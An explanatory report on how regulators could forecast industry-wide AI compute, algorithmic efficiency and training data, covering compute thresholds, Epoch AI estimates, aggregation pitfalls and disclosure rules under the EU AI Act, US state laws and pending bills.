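# Industry-wide forecasts of AI compute, algorithmic progress and training data for regulators

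## What would an industry-wide forecast of AI inputs contain, and who would use it?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google build general-purpose AI models, the software behind chatbots and coding assistants, from three main inputs: computing power, algorithms and data. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) treats the same three as the drivers of progress among the most capable models. An industry-wide forecast of AI inputs estimates how much of each the whole field, rather than a single company, will have at some future date. Its most obvious users are officials who write and enforce AI rules, since some of those rules already depend on how much computing went into a model.

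### Computing power

A computer trains a model by running examples through it and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its errors. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. One arithmetic operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. This total is easy to confuse with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in FLOP per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute to the distance a car has covered and chip speed to how fast it drives.

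Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip of the early 2020s, can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at full speed. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cites New York Times figures of 18 quintillion operations (1.8 × 10^19) for OpenAI's first GPT model in 2018 and nearly an octillion (10^27) for GPT-6 Astra in 2026. A single A100 would take about 16 hours to perform the first number of operations and around five million weeks to perform the second.

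Developers reach such totals by running many chips at once. Because chips differ, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, estimates that training xAI's 2025 model Grok 4 took 246 million hours of H100 time and 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity, and cost about $490 million. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the largest known data center now has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s. It could in theory supply those hours in about a week.

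Forecasters have no agreed standard for which compute to count, so two forecasts can both be right and still give different numbers. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of data and then refine it in post-training, which includes reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for good answers). Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining, partly because later fine-tuning usually added about 1% to the total. A recital of the EU's AI Act counts both stages, plus the compute used to generate synthetic data. The argument for leaving out post-training has weakened since 2024. Bengio and colleagues report that capability gains increasingly come from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, and that reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, also need more compute in training.

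### Algorithms and data, and how they trade against compute

Algorithmic progress is the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a given capability, whether from better algorithms or better data. If the requirement falls threefold in a year, a model that took 9 × 10^25 FLOP to train last year now takes 3 × 10^25. A developer who uses 9 × 10^25 FLOP again gets a model that would have needed 2.7 × 10^26 with last year's methods. That 2.7 × 10^26 is the new model's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since a base year.

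Bengio and colleagues cite a 2024 study that put the gain at 2 to 6 times a year, and later estimates disagree far more widely. They disagree partly because "a given capability" can be measured in different ways. Heim and Koessler point out that the result depends on whether one compares errors in predicting text or scores on a particular test, and on whether one tests before or after post-training. For that reason, they advised regulators not to base rules on effective compute. Forecasters cannot as easily rely on raw compute alone, because it misses part of what makes new models better.

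Language models are trained mostly on text, which developers count in tokens. A token is a word or part of one, and a trillion tokens is roughly 750 billion English words. Developers also put a good deal of labour into improving the quality of the data by filtering out duplicates and harmful material. Training sets have grown from billions to trillions of data points. The supply of human-written text is finite, so a shortage of data could hold back the other two inputs.

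A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past training runs, that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters, its training data and its compute. The usual measure of error is loss, which is how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as the inputs grow, but each tenfold increase reduces it less than the last. Pistillo and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that a formula fitted to smaller models predicted GPT-4's final loss with high accuracy. A model's abilities are harder to predict, since some appear suddenly while loss declines steadily.

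The inputs can partly replace one another. Training a standard language model takes about six operations per parameter per token, so a developer can use the same compute to train a larger model on less text or a smaller model on more. One ratio of text to model size works best, and increasing only one of the two brings diminishing returns. Developers can also use compute to make up for scarce data, by generating synthetic text with one model to train another or by training on the same text several times, though the repeats eventually stop helping. A better algorithm reduces the number of chips needed to get the same result.

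This makes it risky to watch one input alone. Up to 2025, each new generation of GPT had been roughly 100 times larger than the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP for pretraining. OpenAI broke the pattern with GPT-5, which Bengio and colleagues judge probably took less compute than GPT-4.5. It still did better on a range of tests. Extrapolating the growth in compute would have produced a badly wrong forecast, and inferring from the drop in compute that capability had stalled would have been a worse mistake.

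### Why lawmakers chose compute as a first filter

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a model's developer has legal duties. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP. A model above it counts as posing systemic risk unless the developer can show otherwise, and the developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model and reduce its risks. In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold at 10^26 FLOP, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

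The case for compute is largely practical. A developer can calculate the figure from the model's design and the amount of data before training starts, and has to do so anyway to budget for tens of thousands of chips. A regulator can later check it with the company that supplied the computing, without seeing the model or its data. Heim and Koessler contrast this with capability tests, which need a model to test, lack agreed standards and can be gamed by a developer who wants a low score. Training runs that use more compute also cost more. Heim and Koessler estimate that, at 2024 rental prices, the chips cost about $7 million for a 10^25 FLOP run and $70 million for a 10^26 FLOP run, so a threshold at that level spares universities and most small firms. Lawmakers have used similarly crude filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, singles out platforms with 45 million monthly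 users for a closer assessment of their risks.

Compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model is. It correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but only loosely at each step. Heim and Koessler accept this. They would use a compute threshold only to select models for a closer look, and would base most decisions about safeguards on the tests that follow. The AI researcher Sara Hooker had argued that such thresholds could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler replied that the link between compute and risk would probably weaken gradually, and that regulators could update the threshold.

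Figures from December 2026 somewhat weaken that reply. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, Anthropic has stated that most of the Claude models it released this year, including some that pushed the frontier of capabilities, used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training. The Times figure for GPT-6 Astra is almost ten times that. The two counts may not cover the same things, but a threshold at 10^26 would apparently catch one leading developer's flagship model and miss several of another's.

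### Measurements, extrapolations and forecasts

A measurement describes something that has already happened, such as a developer's own count for a finished model. Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4 also describes the past, but it is an estimate based on public statements from xAI that Epoch AI calls "often vague".

An extrapolation carries a past trend forward without estimating how likely the trend is to continue. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Bengio and colleagues note that the same pace until 2030 would allow runs with roughly 3,000 times today's compute. A range around the growth rate reflects only uncertainty about the past rate, although readers often take it as the odds that the pace will hold. Epoch AI, for example, gives a 90% interval of 4 to 6 times a year for growth since 2020, which over four years compounds to between about 260-fold and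 1,300-fold. That range doesn't account for a future slump in investment or a shortage of electricity.

A probabilistic forecast gives either the probability of an outcome that someone can later check, or a range and the probability that the true value will fall inside it. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a question of the first type, about whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before June 2027. Under its rules, a developer's statement determines the answer, or an Epoch AI estimate if there is no statement. Because GPT-6 Astra is at "nearly" 10^27 FLOP, the answer could depend on rounding or on whether the count includes post-training.

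Probabilities also depend on who makes the forecast. Bengio and colleagues report on a pilot study that asked forecasters how likely it was that six years of AI progress would soon happen in two. The median estimate was 20% among specialists in AI forecasting and 8% among superforecasters (generalists with strong forecasting records).

### Whose figures go in

A company knows its own training runs and its plans for the next ones better than anyone else does, but it may share little of this. Anthropic's statement about Claude covers "most" models without giving a figure for each, and a regulator could learn nothing from it about OpenAI or Google.

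Outsiders can cover the whole field, but they have to guess more. Epoch AI tracks data centers through satellite images and building permits, and its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the computing capacity that five leading developers use. Where developers have disclosed too little about a language model, Epoch AI has inferred its training compute from its benchmark scores. This is a reasonable stopgap, but it assumes that the model is about as efficient as others with similar scores. A developer with unusually good algorithms will therefore seem to have used more compute than it did, and this may have happened with Claude.

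To produce an industry aggregate, developers would give confidential figures from their own records to a body they trust, which would publish a total, a range or a distribution without naming any company. The aggregate could include training runs that outsiders never hear about. But it would depend on every company counting in the same way, and they currently have no common standard for doing so.

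### The decisions that depend on them

Proposals for governments to monitor these inputs are older than the laws. Whittlestone and Clark (2021), in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*, urged governments to track computing, data and funding, among other things, because changes in inputs can give earlier warning than the performance of finished systems. They also wanted officials to know which companies controlled the inputs. They predicted that without such monitoring, companies would know more and more that governments did not, and surprised officials would legislate in a hurry. Under their proposal, governments would study what an ordinary customer could see and would not seek privileged access to company information, so a pooled total of confidential figures goes well beyond what they proposed.

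Whittlestone and Clark worried that a measurement office might produce numbers that informed no actual decision. Forecasts of AI inputs would inform clear decisions, such as whether to change the European Union's 10^25 threshold. The European Commission can amend it as algorithms and hardware improve, and needs an estimate of algorithmic progress to do this well. Faster progress is a reason to lower the threshold, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute. It is also a reason to raise it, because more small developers will be able to build capable models and come under the rules.

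Wherever the threshold is set, the regulator needs to know how many models will cross it, because that number determines its workload. Epoch AI projects such counts from investment in the largest training run, the number of models per year and the share of them close in size to the largest. No single developer could supply all of these figures. Under the AI Act, developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, and Commission staff have to read each notification. Specialists take time to recruit, so an office that starts hiring only after the notifications arrive will be short of staff.

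Timing is the hardest of these choices. Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which officials who act early may lock in rules that do not work, while those who wait for firm evidence leave the public exposed. Tracking inputs can give officials some lead time. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, by Epoch AI's estimate, and its construction is visible well before anyone trains a model in it. Algorithmic advances come without such warning. Heim and Koessler recommended that the US government re-examine its threshold at least every couple of months, and more often if efficiency gains sped up.

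## What can industry totals show that one company's figures cannot?

A company's figures show what it has and what it plans to buy, but not whether its rivals will leave enough chips on the market for the plan to work, or whether they have already discovered its best methods. A forecaster can answer such questions only by combining figures from many companies, and the way to combine them differs for compute, data and algorithms.

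### How each input adds up

The industry's total compute is the sum of what each company uses, because a chip that is running a job for Anthropic can't run one for OpenAI. But the leading labs rent much of their capacity, which makes it difficult to count every chip only once. Google owned about five million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), but its AI lab, Google DeepMind, used only about 1.6 million. The rest ran Google's other products, went to cloud customers such as Anthropic, or had not yet been installed. If a regulator asked Google and Anthropic how much compute they had, both answers would include some of the same chips.

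Epoch AI avoids this by counting each chip under the company that uses it. It is less clear who counts as the user when cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run the labs' models for their own customers. Anthropic pays for this computing, while OpenAI did not, at least before 2026. Including or excluding these chips changes a lab's total by about 10 to 25%.

Public text can't be added up across companies the way compute can, because many companies can train on the same web page. The industry's total should count shared text only once. If two labs each train on 20 trillion tokens, and 15 trillion of those come from the same web pages, they have 25 trillion between them, not 40 trillion. Neither lab can work this out alone, because neither knows the overlap. For the same reason, a forecaster estimating when public text will run out should compare the supply with the largest training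 set, not with the sum of all of them. Private data, such as conversations with users, can be added up like compute, because usually only one company has it.

Different labs can find or copy the same method, so adding together every lab's algorithmic improvements would count some discoveries several times. The useful figures are the best efficiency anyone has reached and the time others take to match it. Forecasters can't measure that lag directly, but they can estimate it roughly from the gap between closed models and open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put the gap at four months in June. For hacking and other cyber skills, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* gives six to seven months as of October. Differences in compute and data also contribute to these gaps, so the methods may spread faster or slower than the models' capabilities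 do. If the gap holds, regulators can expect a freely downloadable model to match today's leading closed model within about half a year.

### The adding-up test

Five labs' growth plans can each be sensible but together require more chips than the world will have. Regulators can check for this using the numbers in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while world capacity roughly tripled in 2025. By the end of that year, chips equal to about 16 million H100s were running worldwide.

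If the world kept tripling its capacity every year, it would have about 1.3 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2029. The table shows what share of that total each of the five largest labs would need if it quadrupled its own capacity every year, as OpenAI did. The projections start from Epoch AI's estimates of what each lab used at the end of 2025.

| Lab | Compute used, end of 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of world total needed by end of 2029 |
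|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | 34% |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | 31% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | 24% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | 20% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | 12% |
| All five | 6.13 | | 121% |

Any one of these five labs might conceivably get its share, but they can't all do so, and none of them could discover this from its own plan. Some ambitions conflict even before anyone adds up the figures. Only one lab can have the most compute, for example, and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised his company's lab "industry-leading levels of compute".

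A short formula gives the date at which the plans collide. Let s be the labs' share of world compute today, g the factor by which their compute grows each year, and w the factor for the world. After t years their share is s × (g/w)^t. It reaches 100% when

t = ln(1/s) / ln(g/w)

and from then on the labs can't grow faster than the world does. The five labs start with about 38%, so with g = 4 and w = 3 they would reach the limit after 3.3 years, in spring 2029. Epoch AI's own illustration covers only OpenAI and Anthropic and gives them a combined 20%, the top of its estimate of 15 to 20%. At the same growth rates, these two would double their share in about two and a half years and hold roughly 80% after five. By the formula, they would reach the whole after 5.6 years.

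The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates, which nobody knows well. Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, puts the world's growth since 2022 at 3.3 times a year. At that rate, the two labs would take 8.4 years to reach the limit. But Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that the capacity of the chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If sales keep growing at that pace, growth in the world's total will slow towards the same rate. If it had already slowed to that rate, the two labs would need 3.4 years. If the labs grow no faster than the world, they will never reach the limit.

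In practice, OpenAI and Anthropic would have trouble getting more chips well before they reached 100% of the total. Smaller developers need chips, Google and Meta use many to choose advertisements and posts, and long-term contracts commit much of the rest. If the two companies could never get more than half of the total, their 5.6 years would shrink to 3.2. Epoch AI expects a slowdown at that point, not a sudden stop, because chips would keep improving and labs can train new models with a fixed amount of compute.

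The labs could delay the limit by paying for faster chip production. But Epoch AI calculates that keeping up fourfold growth after the spare capacity is gone would require more than doubling the world's AI capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

Totals can also be more certain than the figures that go into them. The estimate for Google DeepMind has a wide range, from one million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, because Google doesn't publish how it divides its chips. If the errors in the five estimates were independent, they would partly cancel, and the 90% range for the sum would be roughly 5 to 7.5 million. That range would extend about 20% either side of the central estimate, while DeepMind's extends more than 60% above its own. But the errors are not fully independent, since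 the estimates for Google and Meta, for example, use the same guess about how long new chips wait to be installed.

### Why spending is a poor measure of compute

The newest company figures are in dollars. Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, published in November 2026, puts growth at OpenAI at three times a year. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. That quarter's spending exceeded the total for the first half of 2026, which is reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026).

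These growth rates are not a reliable measure of g in the formula, because a dollar buys very different amounts of computing depending on the chip, the date and the contract. In 2025 Anthropic spent about 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing, yet it ended the year with about three quarters of OpenAI's electrical capacity, if OpenAI's estimate in a memo to its investors is right. Epoch AI offers several explanations. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, so that little of the cost fell in 2025. It also relies on chips designed by Amazon and Google, which cost less than Nvidia's, and the two companies may have counted differently.

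Prices have since risen a lot. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic paid about $1.95 per hour for each H100-equivalent in 2024. In October 2026, Google began renting chips equivalent to around 280,000 H100s from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $4.50 per H100-equivalent per hour. With $10 billion a quarter, a company could rent about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the 2024 price, but only about one million at the SpaceX price.

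Anthropic bought much of its recent compute at high prices. About half of the third-quarter spending went on short-term deals, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under its multi-year contracts, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Its compute has therefore probably grown more slowly in 2026 than its spending on it.

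Spending is still useful as a cross-check. Epoch AI's spending-based estimate for OpenAI at the end of 2025 was 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to its estimate of 1.74 million based on electrical capacity. For the end of 2024, the spending-based estimate was about a third higher than the capacity-based one, and its range was wider in both years.

Spending commitments are an even poorer guide to the number of working chips. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the amount due within a year of September 2026 at $70.7 billion, less than a tenth of the total. A regulator who added up several labs' commitments would combine spending on next year's chips with spending on chips for the 2040s. The regulator would also count some money twice, for instance when one AI company rents compute from another that has its own spending commitments.

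### Demand for AI output against the supply of chips

The same kind of comparison can test whether the industry has enough capacity to serve its customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) compares the number of tokens the world's chips could produce with the number people might want. To estimate supply, the researchers imagined running one large open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, which made up about 40% of the world's computing capacity. They calculated how fast the chips could do the arithmetic and move data in and out of memory, then corrected the result using 111 real test runs.

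The researchers found that the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second when replying to 8,000-token requests, but only 500 million when replying to 128,000-token requests. Long requests are typical of AI agents that work through large amounts of code. The researchers expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year.

Demand is harder to measure. The researchers took reports of how heavily staff at Meta and Apple use AI and estimated total use if every software engineer who uses AI daily used it as heavily. The result was 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second. They took their growth rate from other data, which showed that the number of tokens Google processes had been rising about tenfold a year, as had one estimate for all providers together.

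If those rates continue, demand will overtake supply, but when is very uncertain. With the highest demand and the longest requests, demand is already eight times what the chips can serve. With the lowest demand and the shortest requests, demand starts at 1% of supply and takes a little over four years to catch up. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, later found that capacity for agents' work had grown faster than raw computing capacity, which rose 2.6 times. If capacity grows at the rate Li found for agents' work, demand in the lowest case takes about six years to catch up.

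Both sides of the comparison are open to doubt. The supply figure leaves out older Nvidia chips and other makers' chips, but it also assumes that nobody uses the newer Nvidia chips for research or training, although research and training took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025. The demand figure assumes that everyone wants a model as large as Kimi K2.6, although smaller models keep getting better and cheaper to run. The researchers call their estimates highly uncertain.

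Other evidence from 2026 does suggest a shortage. By May, rental prices for AI chips had risen by about 30%, and Anthropic had reduced its customers' quotas at peak hours. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) argued that the industry was not buying enough compute to meet full demand, even with capital spending of nearly $700 billion a year. According to Epoch AI (2026), the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion at the start of the year to $105 billion by August.

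Anthropic could not have told from its own queues whether it had ordered too few chips or the whole world was short of them. The difference matters for policy because a lab that ordered too few can rent from another company, but in a worldwide shortage renting only moves the shortage from one lab to another. When Anthropic rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center in May, SpaceX's own lab gave up the chips Anthropic gained, and the industry's total did not change.

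### Concentration, shared suppliers and outliers

Shares of a total show how concentrated an industry is, and no company can calculate its share without knowing what the others have. Epoch AI's best guess is that the five leading labs together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Ownership is more concentrated, with Google and Meta alone owning about a third. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. US rules could therefore reach most of the world's chips. A regulator elsewhere may have almost no chips within its territory and would depend on what companies abroad choose to report.

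Combining companies' figures also shows where rival labs depend on the same suppliers. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's new data centers and the Google-designed chips that will fill them. Broadcom, which produces those chips for Google, has promised lenders that it will cover part of the losses if Anthropic stops paying. Google has made a similar promise for the buildings, although it competes with Anthropic. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone plan to use the same arrangement for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity by 2028, for labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. Chips also have common bottlenecks. In 2025, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging (joining memory and processor into one unit) limited output, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

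A forecast that treats the labs' shortfalls as unrelated will understate the chance of an industry-wide slump. Suppose each of five labs has a 10% chance each year of missing its target for new compute. If the causes are unrelated, all five will miss in the same year about once in 100,000 years. If the usual cause is trouble at a supplier they all share, the chance of all five missing in a given year could be close to 10%.

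Regulators can also compare one company's surprising result with industry figures. Broadcom doubled the computing capacity of the Google chips it shipped between the second and third quarters of 2026. Across all chipmakers, growth of 2.5 times a year is about 26% a quarter, so Broadcom's jump was far from typical. Regulators can make the same comparison for capabilities. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. This was above the trend for earlier reasoning models, but Bogaart and colleagues caution that it is just one data point. If the next models from other labs also score above that trend, forecasters will have reason to revise it.

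### Do averages hide the leader?

A critic could object that regulators should care least about the typical company. If danger comes from the most powerful model, the lab that matters is the one furthest ahead, and an average can hide its lead. The five labs in the table used an average of 1.2 million H100-equivalents. The average would be the same if one lab used five million and the other four used 280,000 each, but the risks could be very different. A total has the same weakness, and could even fall while the leading lab's advantage grew.

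This is a good argument against publishing only averages and totals. An aggregate can also include the maximum, the range or the gap between first and second place, and outsiders already track some of these. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, a little faster than new capacity as a whole. In a 2024 study of training compute, Epoch AI followed only models that were among the largest when released. It found noticeably faster growth than under its earlier definition of a frontier model, and changing how many models it counted made little difference to the trend.

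The maximum is the hardest number to publish without exposing a company, because with only five labs in the group, readers may easily guess whose figure it is. It is also the number most likely to be too high, because the lab with the highest of several uncertain estimates is often one whose compute the forecaster has overestimated. Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have had the most compute at the end of 2025.

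The lab with the most compute does not necessarily have the most capable model, as Epoch AI points out. A regulator worried about the leading lab would therefore want to know the highest capability score as well as the largest amount of compute. It would still need legal powers over individual companies to identify that lab and test its model.

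## What must companies disclose, and what is missing?

Regulators in the European Union can learn a lot about the compute and data behind individual models, while American regulators are entitled to very little of this information. The figures rarely cover anything more than a few months ahead. The table shows what companies must report, and what they would have to report under one defunct proposal and one new bill.

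| Source of information | What it covers | Who sees it | How far it looks ahead | Published industry total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: notification | Whether a model has reached or will reach 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | To the end of the current training run | A list of models, but no total for compute |
| EU AI Act: documentation | FLOP, energy, amount and origin of data | European Commission, on request | Not at all | None |
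| EU AI Act: training summary | Main sources and rough amount of data | Everyone | Not at all | None |
| US reporting rule (proposed 2024, never in force) | Training runs above 10^26 FLOP and large clusters | US Commerce Department | Six months | None |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | Safety policies and incidents, but no input figures | Everyone (policies), state officials (incidents) | Not at all | Safety incidents only, in California |
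| California's SB 27 (bill) | How each company divides its compute | Everyone | Not at all | None |

### The European Union's AI Act

Since August 2025, the AI Act has imposed duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP (*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, 2025). Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold or of knowing that it will. They can know this before training starts, so the Commission could learn of a large model months before its release, but it won't learn of the model after that one.

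Developers must also keep technical documentation on each model and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. It covers the training compute in FLOP, the training time, the energy used, and the type, origin and amount of training data. It doesn't include a figure for algorithmic efficiency, but the AI Office could estimate one by comparing the compute used to train models from different years that do equally well on tests. If officials requested the documentation for every large model on the European market, they would have better records than any outside forecaster. However, they must keep business secrets confidential, and the Act doesn't require them to compile the figures.

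The public gets only a summary of the content used to train each model. The Commission's template includes the web domains that supplied the most text, which helps outsiders judge how much companies' training sets overlap. The summary is much less useful for measuring growth, because companies report the amount of text in wide bands. The top band starts at 10 trillion tokens, so a company could expand its training set from 15 trillion to 60 trillion without changing its answer.

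### The abandoned US rule and the state laws

In January 2024, the US government used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial mobilization, to privately collect information about frontier models. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent but never finalized it, according to *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

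The rule would have required quarterly reports from any company that was training a model with more than 10^26 FLOP, had a cluster capable of 10^20 operations a second (roughly 100,000 H100s), or planned to do either within six months. The Commerce Department would have seen the near-term plans of every large American developer and could have checked whether they were compatible. Six months is still a short horizon, since a big data center takes two years to build.

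State legislators took a different course. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a controversial AI bill, in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) found that the bills that followed put less weight on liability and more on transparency, which in practice meant publishing safety policies. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on this approach that includes laws outside the United States.

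California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Their developers must publish a report with each new model, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The state's Office of Emergency Services receives reports of serious safety incidents and confidential summaries of the risks from models used internally. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. A company has to know its training compute to tell whether these laws apply, but neither law requires it to report the number.

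California has nonetheless set a precedent for publishing aggregate industry data. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report that combines information about safety incidents without identifying companies. The state could do the same for compute if it had the figures. They would help its Department of Technology, which SB 53 requires to recommend each year whether to change the definition of a frontier model, including its 10^26 threshold.

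The laws also miss some important models and developers. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below 10^26 FLOP, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, so SB 53 apparently requires no release report for them. Revenue tests can leave out developers too. California and New York apply one only to their heavier duties, but a federal draft, the Great American AI Act, would have exempted developers with revenue of $50 million or less from all of its duties, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Under the draft, a well-funded lab with no products could have trained a very large model without having to disclose it.

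A separate California law, AB 2013, requires developers of generative AI to post a summary of their training sets, including the number of data points, which they can give as a general range. Fist and colleagues describe these requirements as limited and find that US law requires almost no public disclosure of technical metrics.

Investors currently learn more about future compute than AI regulators do, though only in dollars. The commitments in Anthropic's financial filing extend much further into the future than the disclosure requirements of any AI law.

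### The bills before Congress and in California

Three federal bills on frontier AI were under discussion in early December 2026. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare them in *The strongest AI bills yet* and find them similar in structure. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The bills focus on testing finished models, and the comparison mentions no requirement to publish industry totals.

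The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. Its original version, from July, called for model cards (short descriptions of a model), risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, according to the sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The frameworks would be public, and the Commerce Department would receive confidential reports on the risks of models used internally. The summary includes no figures for compute, efficiency or data, and no forecasts.

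Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. A company might well have to describe how it trained the model, but by then training would be over, and officials would have no obvious reason to publish the details.

The SAFE AI Act could reveal the most about inputs. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise safety frameworks, incident reports and more transparency, none of which would provide figures for a forecast. But the discussion draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department, require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their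 models' capabilities or inputs grow. To enforce such limits, officials would need to know how much compute each company used last year and how much it planned to use next year. They would then have those figures, though probably in confidence and for one company at a time. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to come into effect.

California State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27 on December 7. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large developers to publish monthly reports, verified by independent evaluators, on how they split their compute between reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers. If the reports gave only percentages, nobody could add them up across companies.

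SB 27 would also cap the share of compute that the largest developers use for frontier research. The cap would apply to developers that have spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and have trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who support the bill and advised one of its sponsors. The cap could make the reported figures less reliable, since a company close to the limit would have a reason to label research as something else.

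Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log the chip type, hours and purpose of every computing job, then publish the share of compute used for each purpose. They argue that extra auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat. They want to use the logs to verify a slowdown in AI development, but a regulator could also convert the logged chip hours into H100-equivalents and add them up for the whole industry.

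### Two proposals for fuller reporting

In 2021, Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to rely on what an ordinary customer could see, but by 2023 Whittlestone was asking for more information. OpenAI had released GPT-4 without disclosing its compute or design, and three leading labs had promised the UK government early access to their models. Mulani and Whittlestone argued in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK* that early access would not give officials enough foresight, partly because some facts about a model can't be learned by using it.

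Under one proposal, labs would voluntarily send "training run reports" to the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence. A lab would file the first version at least a month before training, if possible, and fuller versions during training and before and after release. Each report would give the FLOP and chip-hours, the number, type, location and supplier of the chips, how they were connected, and the results of capability tests, but the proposal did not list training data. Officials could use the reports to forecast capabilities and track improvements in efficiency.

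The reports would have been confidential, and only a few trusted officials could have seen the full versions. Mulani and Whittlestone thought a policy manager and two experts could run the pilot. They didn't propose publishing totals across labs, although the office would have had the figures to calculate them. They kept the scheme voluntary, partly because they feared that mandatory or duplicate requests would reduce the amount and quality of what labs shared. They may be right about labs willing to take part, but a voluntary scheme would get no information from unwilling ones.

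Fist and colleagues generally prefer public disclosure to private reports. They want companies and industry bodies, such as the Frontier Model Forum, to publish scaling laws for reinforcement learning and estimates of how much pretraining, post-training, algorithms and data have each contributed to progress. They would also like each company to publish the growth in its effective compute, what data it trains on and how it divides its compute among uses. But they oppose legally requiring any of this and would reserve mandates for information about managing risks.

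They argue that publication would do little commercial harm. Most frontier companies in the United States and China probably already understand the industry-level metrics, so rivals would gain little. Companies also used to publish such information. OpenAI described GPT-3's design, training and data in detail in 2020, and Google published detailed scaling laws in 2022.

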